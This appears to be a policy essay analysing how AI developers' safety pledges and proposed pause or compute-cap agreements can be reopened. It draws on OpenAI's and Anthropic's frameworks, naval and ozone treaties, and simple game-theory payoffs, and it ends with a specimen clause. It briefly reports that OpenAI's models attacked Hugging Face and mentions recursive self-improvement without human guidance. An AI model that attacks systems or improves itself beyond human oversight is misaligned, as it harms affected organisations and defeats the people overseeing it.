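
The only reason the signatories gave for revising their commitments is scientific progress. That covers a company that discovers its test for bioweapons knowledge was too easy, but not one that is losing customers to a rival. However, nobody decides whether a company's stated reason qualifies. The signatories may also withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, and the capability of an unreleased model could easily fall under that exception.

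Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends promises that companies expect to revise. He compares early safety frameworks to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to find its faults. He argues that doing the research first could take decades and that the risks may arrive sooner. He would rather critics ask how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list and eventually resolve open questions, than complain that the first versions lack rigour.

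This is a good argument for revising a commitment when a company learns more about a danger, but a weaker one for revising it when a competitor succeeds, since a rival's new model doesn't make the company's own model any safer.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's framework rests on a different argument, that a safeguard can do less good once a rival has behaved badly. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps amateurs break into computer networks and does nothing to prevent its misuse. Attackers can use that model, so OpenAI's refusal to help them prevents less harm than before. OpenAI might then decide that some of its safeguards no longer do enough good to justify their drawbacks.

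OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says the company "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

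This trigger is easier to check than the others in the table because it applies only when a rival "releases" a model, which is a public event. Secret training runs and models used only in-house don't count. It is harder to judge whether the rival's safeguards are "comparable", because anyone can try to trick its chatbot into giving dangerous answers, but outsiders can't see how well it monitors customers' accounts for misuse. Because OpenAI only "may" adjust, nobody can predict from the clause what it would do.

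The requirement to stay more protective helps prevent a downward spiral. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a rival's scored 5, OpenAI could drop to 6. The rival couldn't then use an identical clause to lower its own safeguards, because OpenAI's would still be stronger. But a third developer at 2 would let both of them drop to 3, so the least careful developer would set the minimum for the others.

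The people who make these judgments all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. By November 2026, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could also oversee safety decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the adjustment clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

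It isn't clear whether the clause will survive. In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its reason was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds largely drawn up in 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists changes including closer monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more computing power for understanding how models reason. None of the listed changes concerns competitors. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified the Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk. The four conditions therefore seem to have applied at least until then, but a rival shouldn't assume that the rewritten framework will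 keep them.

### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building AGI first, so a rival's progress would tighten OpenAI's obligations instead of loosening them. The promise applies only if the rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so the two projects would have to negotiate most of the terms when the rival was already close to AGI.

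OpenAI's framework and charter together give it a commercial incentive to conclude that a strong rival is careless, and OpenAI itself makes that judgment. If it reaches that conclusion, the framework may allow it to relax its safeguards, and the charter doesn't require it to stop competing, as it otherwise might.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to Outlook India, Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. Under earlier versions, the company promised to have those safeguards ready before a model reached the relevant level, or to pause until they were. Those versions already made some allowance for competitors. The first allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency. Under the second, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold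 without equivalent measures.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing a roadmap of planned safety work and reports on the risks of the company's models.

A "significant lead" is hard to measure, even for an honest company. Anthropic can test its own unreleased models, but it can only guess at those of OpenAI or Google. If it overestimates them, it will conclude that it has no lead and carry on. And if the few months that usually separate American frontier companies don't count as a significant lead, the policy would almost never require Anthropic to pause.

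### From a conditional offer to a delay

Anthropic also offered to slow down in June 2026. Its condition, as the Council on Foreign Relations quoted it, was demanding but required only several well-resourced developers to stop, so a small developer's refusal wouldn't necessarily defeat it. Tech Trenches, a critic, described the offer as applying only if every rival did the same, which probably overstates the condition, and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

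Amodei's first essay on the subject, "We Must Pace the Frontier", appeared on 12 September. He argued that slowing down for even a year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their models safer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators employee-level access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the only one that doesn't depend on anyone else.

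Anthropic published its stock-market prospectus on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from it that the company would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own and thought the effort had to cover the whole industry. But Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed a training run on its own.

Amodei gave the details on 30 November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better security and better alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. It therefore delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision.

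Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Unlike the condition in the February policy, this one depends on Anthropic's opinion of its own work and has nothing to do with rivals.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models that autumn. Tech Trenches says the pause applies to some newer models and will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

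### The 14-day wait

The second essay also introduced a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

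The rule applies to an important source of the company's speed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself, according to WPXI. But 14 days is much shorter than the initial wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

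Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the 14-day wait. The exemption makes sense because the new model may be the best tool available for finding its own faults, but the same work often improves capabilities too. For example, if a new model spends a week finding errors in training data, the next model may become both safer and more capable. Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say anyone will monitor the wait or record which projects used the model.

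According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic could therefore drop the 14-day rule next year without breaking its word, so a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

### What outsiders could tell about the delay

Outsiders can't check either the old start date or the new one, as Tech Trenches objected. A reader of StanislavKrym's repost of the essay suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be ready to use its computing power for their later training anyway. Anthropic would then be presenting a delay that was part of its normal schedule as a sacrifice.

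The prospectus is the best evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the delay outright. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect it from theft. The legal risk of a false statement in a prospectus persuaded even Tech Trenches that some delay took place. If the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, the timing also supports Anthropic's account, because the company disclosed the delay before the November start date and so wasn't making excuses for a missed deadline.

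The legal risk supports only a limited conclusion. The company reportedly told investors about a delay of more than a month for security, while the essay gives six weeks or more and adds alignment as a reason. Investors usually sue when a company hides bad news and they lose money. They would find it harder to show that an exaggerated delay caused them a loss. The prospectus also doesn't show what the company did with its computers during the delay.

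Other defenders point to staff reassignments. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, many of them from pretraining and other training teams. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. One commenter on the repost lists this among several sacrifices Anthropic is making besides the delay. Another thinks that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a secret training run.

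Moving people to other projects is more convincing than announcing a date, because the company loses their work on new capabilities. More employees would also notice a lie, since those who were moved know where they work. But the numbers also come from Amodei's essay, so they aren't independent evidence, and a company can still start a training run after moving 100 people. There is a real chance that a whistleblower would come forward, but it is hard to estimate.

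How much a delay would cost Anthropic is also uncertain. More than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so releasing a model late could cost it a lot. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors without similar constraints. Yet its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, WPXI reports. The rise suggests that investors weren't alarmed by the delay, but it doesn't prove that they approved, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches.

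A rival can infer from all this that Anthropic probably delayed a run, but only Anthropic knows how much longer it waited than it would have anyway.

### Why a company may refuse to stop alone

Anthropic's defenders have a serious argument for taking rivals into account. If the most careful developer stops regardless of what the others do, the less careful ones will build the most powerful systems. The commenter who pointed to the staff moves illustrates this by supposing that AI development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic is in front and a 60% chance if someone else is. On those numbers, Anthropic makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, unless its example persuades the others to stop. Amodei's position is similar, although he adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

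The argument depends on Anthropic being right that it is careful. Every developer can make the same claim about itself, and if they all do, they will all keep going. Racing to stay in front also makes the others hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify racing. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place, which weakens the case for protecting a lead.

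In the numerical example, an unconditional promise can backfire. Suppose developer A promises to pause in every period, whatever B does. B can then race forever and collect 6 each period, which is worth 6/(1−0.6) = 15 at a patience of 0.6. Pausing is worth only 10 to B, so B races and A gets 0. If A instead promises to pause only for as long as B does, the value of racing to B falls to 9 while pausing is still worth 10, so B has a reason to pause.

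### When the company judges its own excuse

In that example, A and B each see whether the other has paused. The company clauses rely on judgements that other developers can't check as easily, such as how dangerous a rival's model is or how large a lead the company has.

Suppose developers A and B are both pausing, and A has reserved the right to race for one period if a third developer, C, releases a dangerous model without safeguards. C releases a model. A tests it privately and finds it harmless, but tells B it is dangerous and starts racing. B has no tests of its own, so it has to decide whether to believe A.

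If B believes A, it keeps pausing. A gets 6 in this period and returns to the pause in the next, so the lie is worth 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 12. If B doesn't believe A, it treats the move as a breach and races from then on, and A gets 9. Telling the truth and keeping the pause is worth 10. If p is the probability that B believes A, lying pays when:

12p + 9(1−p) > 10

This gives 3p > 1, so p > 1/3. A gains from inventing an excuse if B will believe it more than one time in three, even though an open breach would leave A worse off.

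B could remove the temptation by believing A no more than a third of the time. But when C's model really was dangerous, B would then punish A at least two times in three, and the pause would collapse even though A had acted honestly and both developers wanted to keep it. To avoid both mistakes, B needs evidence about C's model that A doesn't control.

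## Writing the terms for reopening before they are needed

Developers A and B would have fewer such disputes if they agreed at the start on when the terms may change, who decides, and how long each must wait before acting. The start is the best time to settle these rules because neither developer knows yet which of them will want to reopen the deal. After a breakthrough at A, A would want reopening to be easy and B would want it to be hard.

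Governments have far more experience writing terms for reopening agreements than AI companies do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer for lessons about a compute cap. None of these treaties specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has met its goal.

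### If the agreement says nothing

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets default rules for how states end or leave treaties. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, either as the treaty provides or at any time with every party's consent. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no terms on ending or leaving, no party may withdraw unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

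Article 62 allows a party to leave a treaty only if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must "radically" transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks a likely case would be a state outside an AI treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That seems optimistic, because anyone who signs a compute cap today foresees that outsiders may catch up. The cap would also require the same conduct after they did, even if it had become a bad bargain.

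The International Court of Justice took a strict view of changed circumstances in 1997, when Hungary wanted to get out of a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to the political upheaval since 1989, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge. The court held that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already contained terms for dealing with them.

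These articles bind only states, but a developer that pleaded changed circumstances would be no more convincing than a state. It would be making the claim after the event, would gain if the claim were accepted, and would rely largely on evidence it had chosen itself. A written trigger lets the parties decide beforehand what counts as a change and who checks whether one has happened.

### A fixed expiry date

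An expiry date needs no judge because everyone can tell whether it has passed. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats limited duration as insurance. States sign agreements without knowing how later events will alter the benefits, and an end date limits how long a party can be stuck with a bad deal. Her model predicts that states will choose a limited term more often when they face more uncertainty or dislike risk more, and less often when a limited term has greater drawbacks, such as the burden of negotiating again. Her data on actual agreements supported these predictions.

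The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an example. West Germany and Italy, which had civil nuclear industries to protect, resisted a permanent commitment. The treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

A limited term also lowers the stakes of the first negotiation, because a party that does badly can try again. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, credit Koremenos with this point and with the claim that planned renegotiation needn't weaken the future rewards that keep parties honest. For A and B, the second claim holds only if they expect to renew.

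Suppose their pause is in its last period before expiry. They will renew it with probability q, and a renewed pause will last. If they don't renew, both race from then on, which is worth 2/0.4 = 5 to each. Keeping the pause in the last period is worth:

4 + 0.6 × [10q + 5(1−q)] = 7 + 3q

Breaking the pause is still worth 9, so A and B keep it only if q is at least 2/3. If renewal is less likely than that, both will race in the last period. Since they know this in advance, restraint in the period before earns no future reward either, so they race then too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier period.

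Finke warns that companies confident that a cap will expire could use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development. Developer A might quietly buy chips that it can't yet use for a large run, and developer B might learn of them only when A refuses to renew. The parties can make this harder by having the agreement renew automatically unless several of them object well before it ends.

### Scheduled reviews

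A review reopens the terms on a set date while the agreement stays in force. This is especially useful when capabilities are private, because no developer has to ask for a meeting. If developer A suddenly requests one, developer B may suspect a breakthrough and prepare to race, but B can't infer anything about A's capabilities from a meeting that was scheduled in advance.

The naval treaties of the 1930s scheduled reviews ahead of their expiry dates. The 1936 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, called for Britain to start consultations in late 1940 for a conference in 1941, a year before the treaty ended. The 1930 London treaty similarly scheduled a conference for 1935 and expired at the end of 1936. At the conference that opened in 1935, Japan demanded a fleet as large as any other power's, and it walked out in January 1936. Because the conference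 was held early, the other governments still had almost a year to negotiate a replacement.

A developer that knows the review date can hold back a strong result until the meeting is over. An outside tester could make that harder by choosing the test dates without warning. Finke proposes a first term of five years for a treaty between states, but a cap between leading American companies would need review at least twice a year, because they are usually only a few months apart in capability.

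Finke would use the five years to set up an organisation that proposes conditions for loosening the cap. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. His model is the ozone regime, in which governments first committed to research in 1985 and added limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster, he would impose the cap immediately and postpone only the conditions for loosening it. This gives the parties time to learn, but they would be accepting a cap without knowing those conditions. A party that benefits from the cap could also reject every proposal.

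### Named triggers

A named trigger ties reopening to an event instead of a date. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a cap by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies work hard to meet it on paper.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether it has been met, from evidence they all trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** each state keeps a plausible way out if its own assessment changes.
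- **Precedent:** earlier agreements have used the condition successfully.

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The table gives his ratings of the main candidates, which are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
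| No recent harm from AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal in exceptional circumstances | Low | High | Low | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. An experiment Finke describes could serve as a model for a test. Testers with a strong incentive to succeed spent about 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers from an AI system, and none got them for all ten test questions. When anyone could try, several people did so within five days. A cap that loosened after the first result would have loosened too early. A condition based on the absence of incidents could keep the cap in place too long, because someone who wants it to stay could cause an incident.

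Finke's ranking suits governments that broadly agree about the danger. Rival companies have more reason to put verifiability first. If A and B can't agree on whether a trigger has occurred, B has to decide whether to take A's word, as with developer C's model.

### How the naval powers raised their own limit

The 1930 London treaty limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy stayed outside that part of it. The three powers therefore added an *escalator clause*, Article 21 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). It let a party exceed its limits if it believed that an outsider's new construction had "materially affected" its national security. The party had to tell the others how much more it would build and why, but it didn't have to prove its claim or wait for their consent.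 The others could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

By 1936 the parties were using the clause to keep or convert ships they already had. The State Department *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that Britain had decided to invoke it over four cruisers. The American government had suggested that Japan invoke it too, and Japan was ready to do so to keep surplus submarines. The requirement that a party declare its security affected restrains no one if another party can suggest the declaration.

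The United States, Britain and France wrote tighter terms in the 1936 treaty. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, and set a separate condition for raising each limit. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose without anyone having to find out what guns Japan was making.

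The trigger for tonnage was harder to apply. Under Article 25, a party could go over the limit only if a power outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded it. The party wanting to do so had to state exactly what it planned and why. All the parties would then consult for up to three months to keep the increases as small as possible, after which each was free to act. Article 26 dealt with other changes of circumstances, but allowed a party only to alter its building programme for the year, not to build bigger ships.

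Reports of large Japanese battleships were circulating by early 1938. Members of the British Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), and Time magazine reported 46,000. Naval attachés in Tokyo had earlier thought 50,000 tons possible, according to a telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

On 5 February, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its naval plans. They wrote that without explicit assurances they would have to treat the reports about those plans as authentic, according to a chronology on ibiblio. Hansard records that Japan replied a week later, refusing to provide the information or discuss limits on tonnage and guns. Japanese naval circles said that a weaker navy needs secrecy, according to *NAVY STRENGTH* on Papers Past.

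The refusal divided American officials. Norman Davis, who had signed the treaty for the United States, thought the government couldn't certify that Japan had authorised or built such ships, so he wanted to rely on Article 26, according to documents from the Office of the Historian. The Navy preferred Article 25. In the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), dated 8 March, the Secretary called Article 25 "open to serious objection" because the government lacked completely convincing evidence.

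The three governments used Article 25 anyway. After three months of talks, they signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain had wanted a lower tonnage limit and announced that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard. The Americans had wanted no upper limit, so the compulsory consultation preserved a ceiling they were ready to abandon.

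Japan had started building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and its sister ship *Musashi* in March 1938. Each displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. The signatories were right that Japan was exceeding their limit, but they badly underestimated by how much. Their new limit was at least 15,000 tons too low to match the Japanese ships.

The gun trigger depended on a missing signature instead of a secret fact. An agreement to cap compute could similarly treat an outsider's refusal to answer questions about its training runs as evidence that it is above the cap. But a signatory that wants looser terms could question an outsider that is sure to refuse. A refusal should therefore lead only to consultation and a limited increase in the cap. The parties might also prefer to bring the outsider into the agreement and keep the cap unchanged.

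### Amendment by vote

When every change needs unanimous consent, a party that is doing well under the old terms can block a new one or demand something in return for agreeing. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoids this problem for some decisions. Its parties can *adjust* the controls on chemicals it already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice, without national ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

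The parties used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The original protocol would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the decade. The parties adjusted it to end that use by 2000 and adopted an amendment that added other chemicals. The adjustment bound every party from March 1991, whereas the amendment took effect in August 1992 and only for countries that had ratified it. In 1992 another adjustment brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. In practice the parties have made such decisions by consensus, perhaps partly because a country has less to gain by holding out when it could lose a vote.

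Developers could use the same method to lower a compute cap as algorithms improve, without reopening the rest of the agreement. However, a majority could choose a limit that mainly hurts one rival. This would be hard to spot because a developer that has secretly found a much more efficient algorithm can vote for a lower cap, lose little by it, and appear public-spirited. A double majority like Montreal's, with larger and smaller developers voting as separate groups, would give some protection. A and B would also need more signatories, since a majority vote between two parties requires both to agree.

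### An escape clause that costs something to use

An *escape clause* lets a party temporarily depart from an agreement under stated conditions. Trade treaties often include one. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), for example, allowed a country to protect an industry temporarily if imports were causing it serious injury.

Rosendorff and Milner model two governments in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, political pressure changes how much a government would gain by raising trade barriers, and the other government can't see that pressure. Each can comply, pay an agreed cost to escape the agreement for one period, or defect and end the cooperation for good. If the gain is smaller than the cost, a government complies. If the gain is larger, it escapes, provided that paying the cost and returning to cooperation is better than defecting. Governments escape constantly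 if the cost is very low, so the treaty achieves little, but if the cost is very high, they break the treaty as soon as pressure becomes severe.

The same reasoning works for A and B. Let A race for one period while B keeps pausing, if A pays a cost k and returns to the pause afterwards. In an ordinary period, keeping the pause is still worth 10 to A and breaking it 9. Using the escape clause is worth:

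6 − k + 0.6 × 10 = 12 − k

A does best by keeping the pause as long as k is more than 2. In a period when a breakthrough raises A's payoff from racing alone to 8, breaking the pause is worth 11, as before, and using the escape clause is worth:

8 − k + 0.6 × 10 = 14 − k

A now prefers escape to breach if k is less than 3. Any k between 2 and 3 therefore works in both situations. If k is 2.5, escaping in an ordinary period is worth 9.5 to A, less than the 10 it gets by pausing. After a breakthrough, escaping is worth 11.5, more than the 11 it gets by breaking the agreement. A developer therefore gains from using the clause only if it has really had a breakthrough.

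B only has to check that A has paid, which it can do without seeing A's model. Rosendorff and Milner likewise expect an international institution to report on payment rather than enforce it. If A pays the 2.5 to B, A gets 5.5 in that period and B gets 2.5. The total is 8, the same as when both pause. Developers that expect to pay as often as they are paid can therefore still value the agreement at about 10, provided their breakthroughs rarely coincide.

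The example assumes that the advantage lasts only one period. If it lasted longer, A would pay 2.5 each time and never return to the pause, since 5.5 is more than 4. A limit on repeated use would prevent this. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger, two trade economists, studied a World Trade Organization rule under which a government that has protected an industry must wait at least as long as the protection lasted before protecting it again. In their model, such a limit can leave governments better off on average when each has private information.

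Trade history suggests that the consequences of using an escape clause affect how often governments use it. Governments used GATT's escape clause, which entitled injured exporters to compensation or retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which protect domestic industries without giving exporters that right, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Rosendorff and Milner attribute the gap mainly to this difference, although the escape clause also required stronger proof of injury.

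A's willingness to pay the price shows how badly it wants to race, but not whether racing is safe. The developer most willing to pay may be the one with the most powerful new model, and therefore the one the others most want to stop. A single period of racing might also put A so far ahead that it never needs to return to the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms-control treaties rarely contain temporary escape clauses, and attribute this to weaker domestic pressures. The risk of an irreversible lead may be another reason. If the agreement caps compute, letting a developer exceed the cap by a small amount would be safer than suspending the cap completely.

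A cash penalty would probably work poorly, since a rich developer would hardly notice it and payments between rivals could cause antitrust trouble. A developer could instead give up two units of computing power from its next training run for each extra unit it uses now. Another option is to let the others match whatever it does. If B can race as soon as A does, A gets 2 in that period instead of 6, and escaping is worth only 2 + 6 = 8. A would then use the clause only if something else, such as an outsider's progress, had already made the pause less valuable. The matching right in the 1930 naval treaty had this effect, but OpenAI's promise to adjust its safeguards if a rival is careless includes no comparable penalty.

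### Withdrawal with notice

A withdrawal clause lets a party leave permanently after giving the others notice. Many arms treaties allow this when "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's supreme interests, and the country usually decides for itself whether that has happened. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on this ground in 2002 to build missile defences. Among the treaties Finke surveyed, the required notice ranges from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington naval treaty.

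Finke recommends a four-month notice period for a compute cap. He imagines an outside state, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run as large as the cap allows and starts to build a data centre for them. The signatories would need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a frontier data centre of about a gigawatt is 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in around four, so he uses the shorter figure. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and a co-author examined, so it is fairly short but not unusual.

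The calculation depends on construction times staying the same and on the signatories having no earlier warning. With reliable monitoring of large chip purchases, they could accept a longer notice period. Companies might need a shorter one, because an entrant that can rent an existing data centre doesn't have to build anything. Finke's method also covers only the threat from outside. If A leaves and B needs six months to reassemble a training team, four months' notice gives A a two-month head start.

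Suppose A has to keep pausing for one period after giving notice, and both developers race from then on. Withdrawal is worth 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 to A, compared with 10 for staying and 9 for a sudden breach. After the breakthrough, withdrawal is still worth 7 and breach is worth 11. Notice removes the advantage of surprise, so a developer that wants that advantage won't give notice. The clause helps an honest party leave in an orderly way, but it doesn't stop a secret training run.

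Negotiations over the notice period may reveal what a party expects. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts terms that make exit costly. If A insists on a very short notice period, B might reasonably suspect that A expects to pull ahead.

The agreement should also say what happens to the remaining parties if one withdraws. According to the text of the Washington naval treaty on Papers Past, notice from one power ended the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later. This rule protects the other parties from staying bound after a rival leaves, but it also lets any one party end the agreement for everyone.

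Drafters should also deal with cancelled notices. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day remained. Many governments still don't recognise that withdrawal.

### A specimen clause for a compute cap

The figures in this clause are illustrative, and American developers would still need to solve the antitrust problem with any joint cap.

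> 1. Until 31 December 2028, no party will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train any one model (the "limit"). The agreement will then continue for a year at a time, unless at least a third of the parties object six months before it is due to end.
>
> 2. The parties will review the limit every six months. An independent monitor will inspect each party's computing records at times it chooses and report to the parties 30 days before each review.
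>
> 3. If the monitor finds that a developer outside the agreement is probably training a model above the limit, or could start to do so within four months, the parties will consult for 30 days. The monitor may treat a refusal to answer its questions as evidence. If the parties can't agree on a response, the limit will rise for all of them to the monitor's estimate of the outsider's level.
>
> 4. Two-thirds of the parties may lower the limit with 60 days' notice, if they include a majority of the three largest parties and a majority of the rest. Any other change, except an increase under paragraph 3, needs the consent of all parties.
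>
> 5. A party may exceed the limit by up to a quarter in one training run without giving a reason. It must tell the monitor beforehand and keep its next run below the limit by at least twice the excess. It may not use this paragraph again for a year.
>
> 6. A party may withdraw with four months' written notice and must respect the limit until the notice ends. If it cancels the notice, any later withdrawal needs a new four-month notice period. Any other party may leave on the same date.

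## Deciding what to do when a new developer appears

Suppose a third developer, C, nearly catches up with A and B while they are pausing. C has signed nothing and keeps racing. It wins customers that A and B would otherwise have served, and it may build the kind of model they were holding off on building. Pausing together is therefore worth 3 per period to each, down from 4. If A or B races while the other pauses, the one that races gets 5 instead of 6, because it now competes with C. If A and B both race, assume each still gets 2.

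They keep the pause only if:

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1−δ)

Multiplying by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so the pause holds only if δ ≥ 2/3. A and B have a patience of only 0.6, so each gets 3/0.4 = 7.5 from keeping the pause and 5 + 3 = 8 from breaking it. C's arrival has ended a pause that used to hold by a margin of 1, even though A and B are as worried about the dangers as before.

Now suppose A and B replace the pause with a compute cap that lets both keep training at a moderate pace. Each gets 3.2 when both comply. A developer that breaks the cap gets 4.4, one that complies alone gets 0.8, and mutual racing is still worth 2. The condition becomes:

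3.2/(1−δ) ≥ 4.4 + 2δ/(1−δ)

This gives δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.6, complying is worth 8 and breaking the cap is worth 7.4, so the cap holds. Cheating is less attractive than it was under the old pause, when a developer that cheated would gain 2 at once and lose 1 in every later period. Under the cap, it gains 1.2 at once, because its rival is no longer paused, and loses 1.2 in every later period.

The result assumes that C's arrival makes pausing less valuable but leaves the value of racing unchanged. If a three-way race were more dangerous and were worth only 1 each to A and B, they would need a patience of only 0.5 to sustain the old pause, and it would survive. A and B should therefore consider how C changes the value of racing as well as the value of pausing.

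Loosening is a mistake if it makes compliance worth much less than 3.2, which could happen if the extra training raises the risk of a disaster or gives C better models to copy. If compliance were worth 2.8 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the cap would hold only with a patience of at least 2/3, and it would fail just as the pause did. At a patience of 0.6, compliance has to be worth at least 2.96. Loosening is also a mistake if A and B have overestimated C, because they would then be taking risks to stay ahead of a developer that wasn't going to catch them.

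### Four possible responses

| Response | When it can work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Admit C** | C does better by joining than by racing while A and B hold back | C may ask for special terms, and can still cheat after signing |
| **Restrict C's inputs** | C relies on chips, cloud services or models that A, B or their governments control | Private companies may need a government to do it, and C may find other suppliers |
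| **Loosen the cap** | A and B would both keep the new cap, and the extra risk is small | Everyone moves faster, and C may have more to copy |
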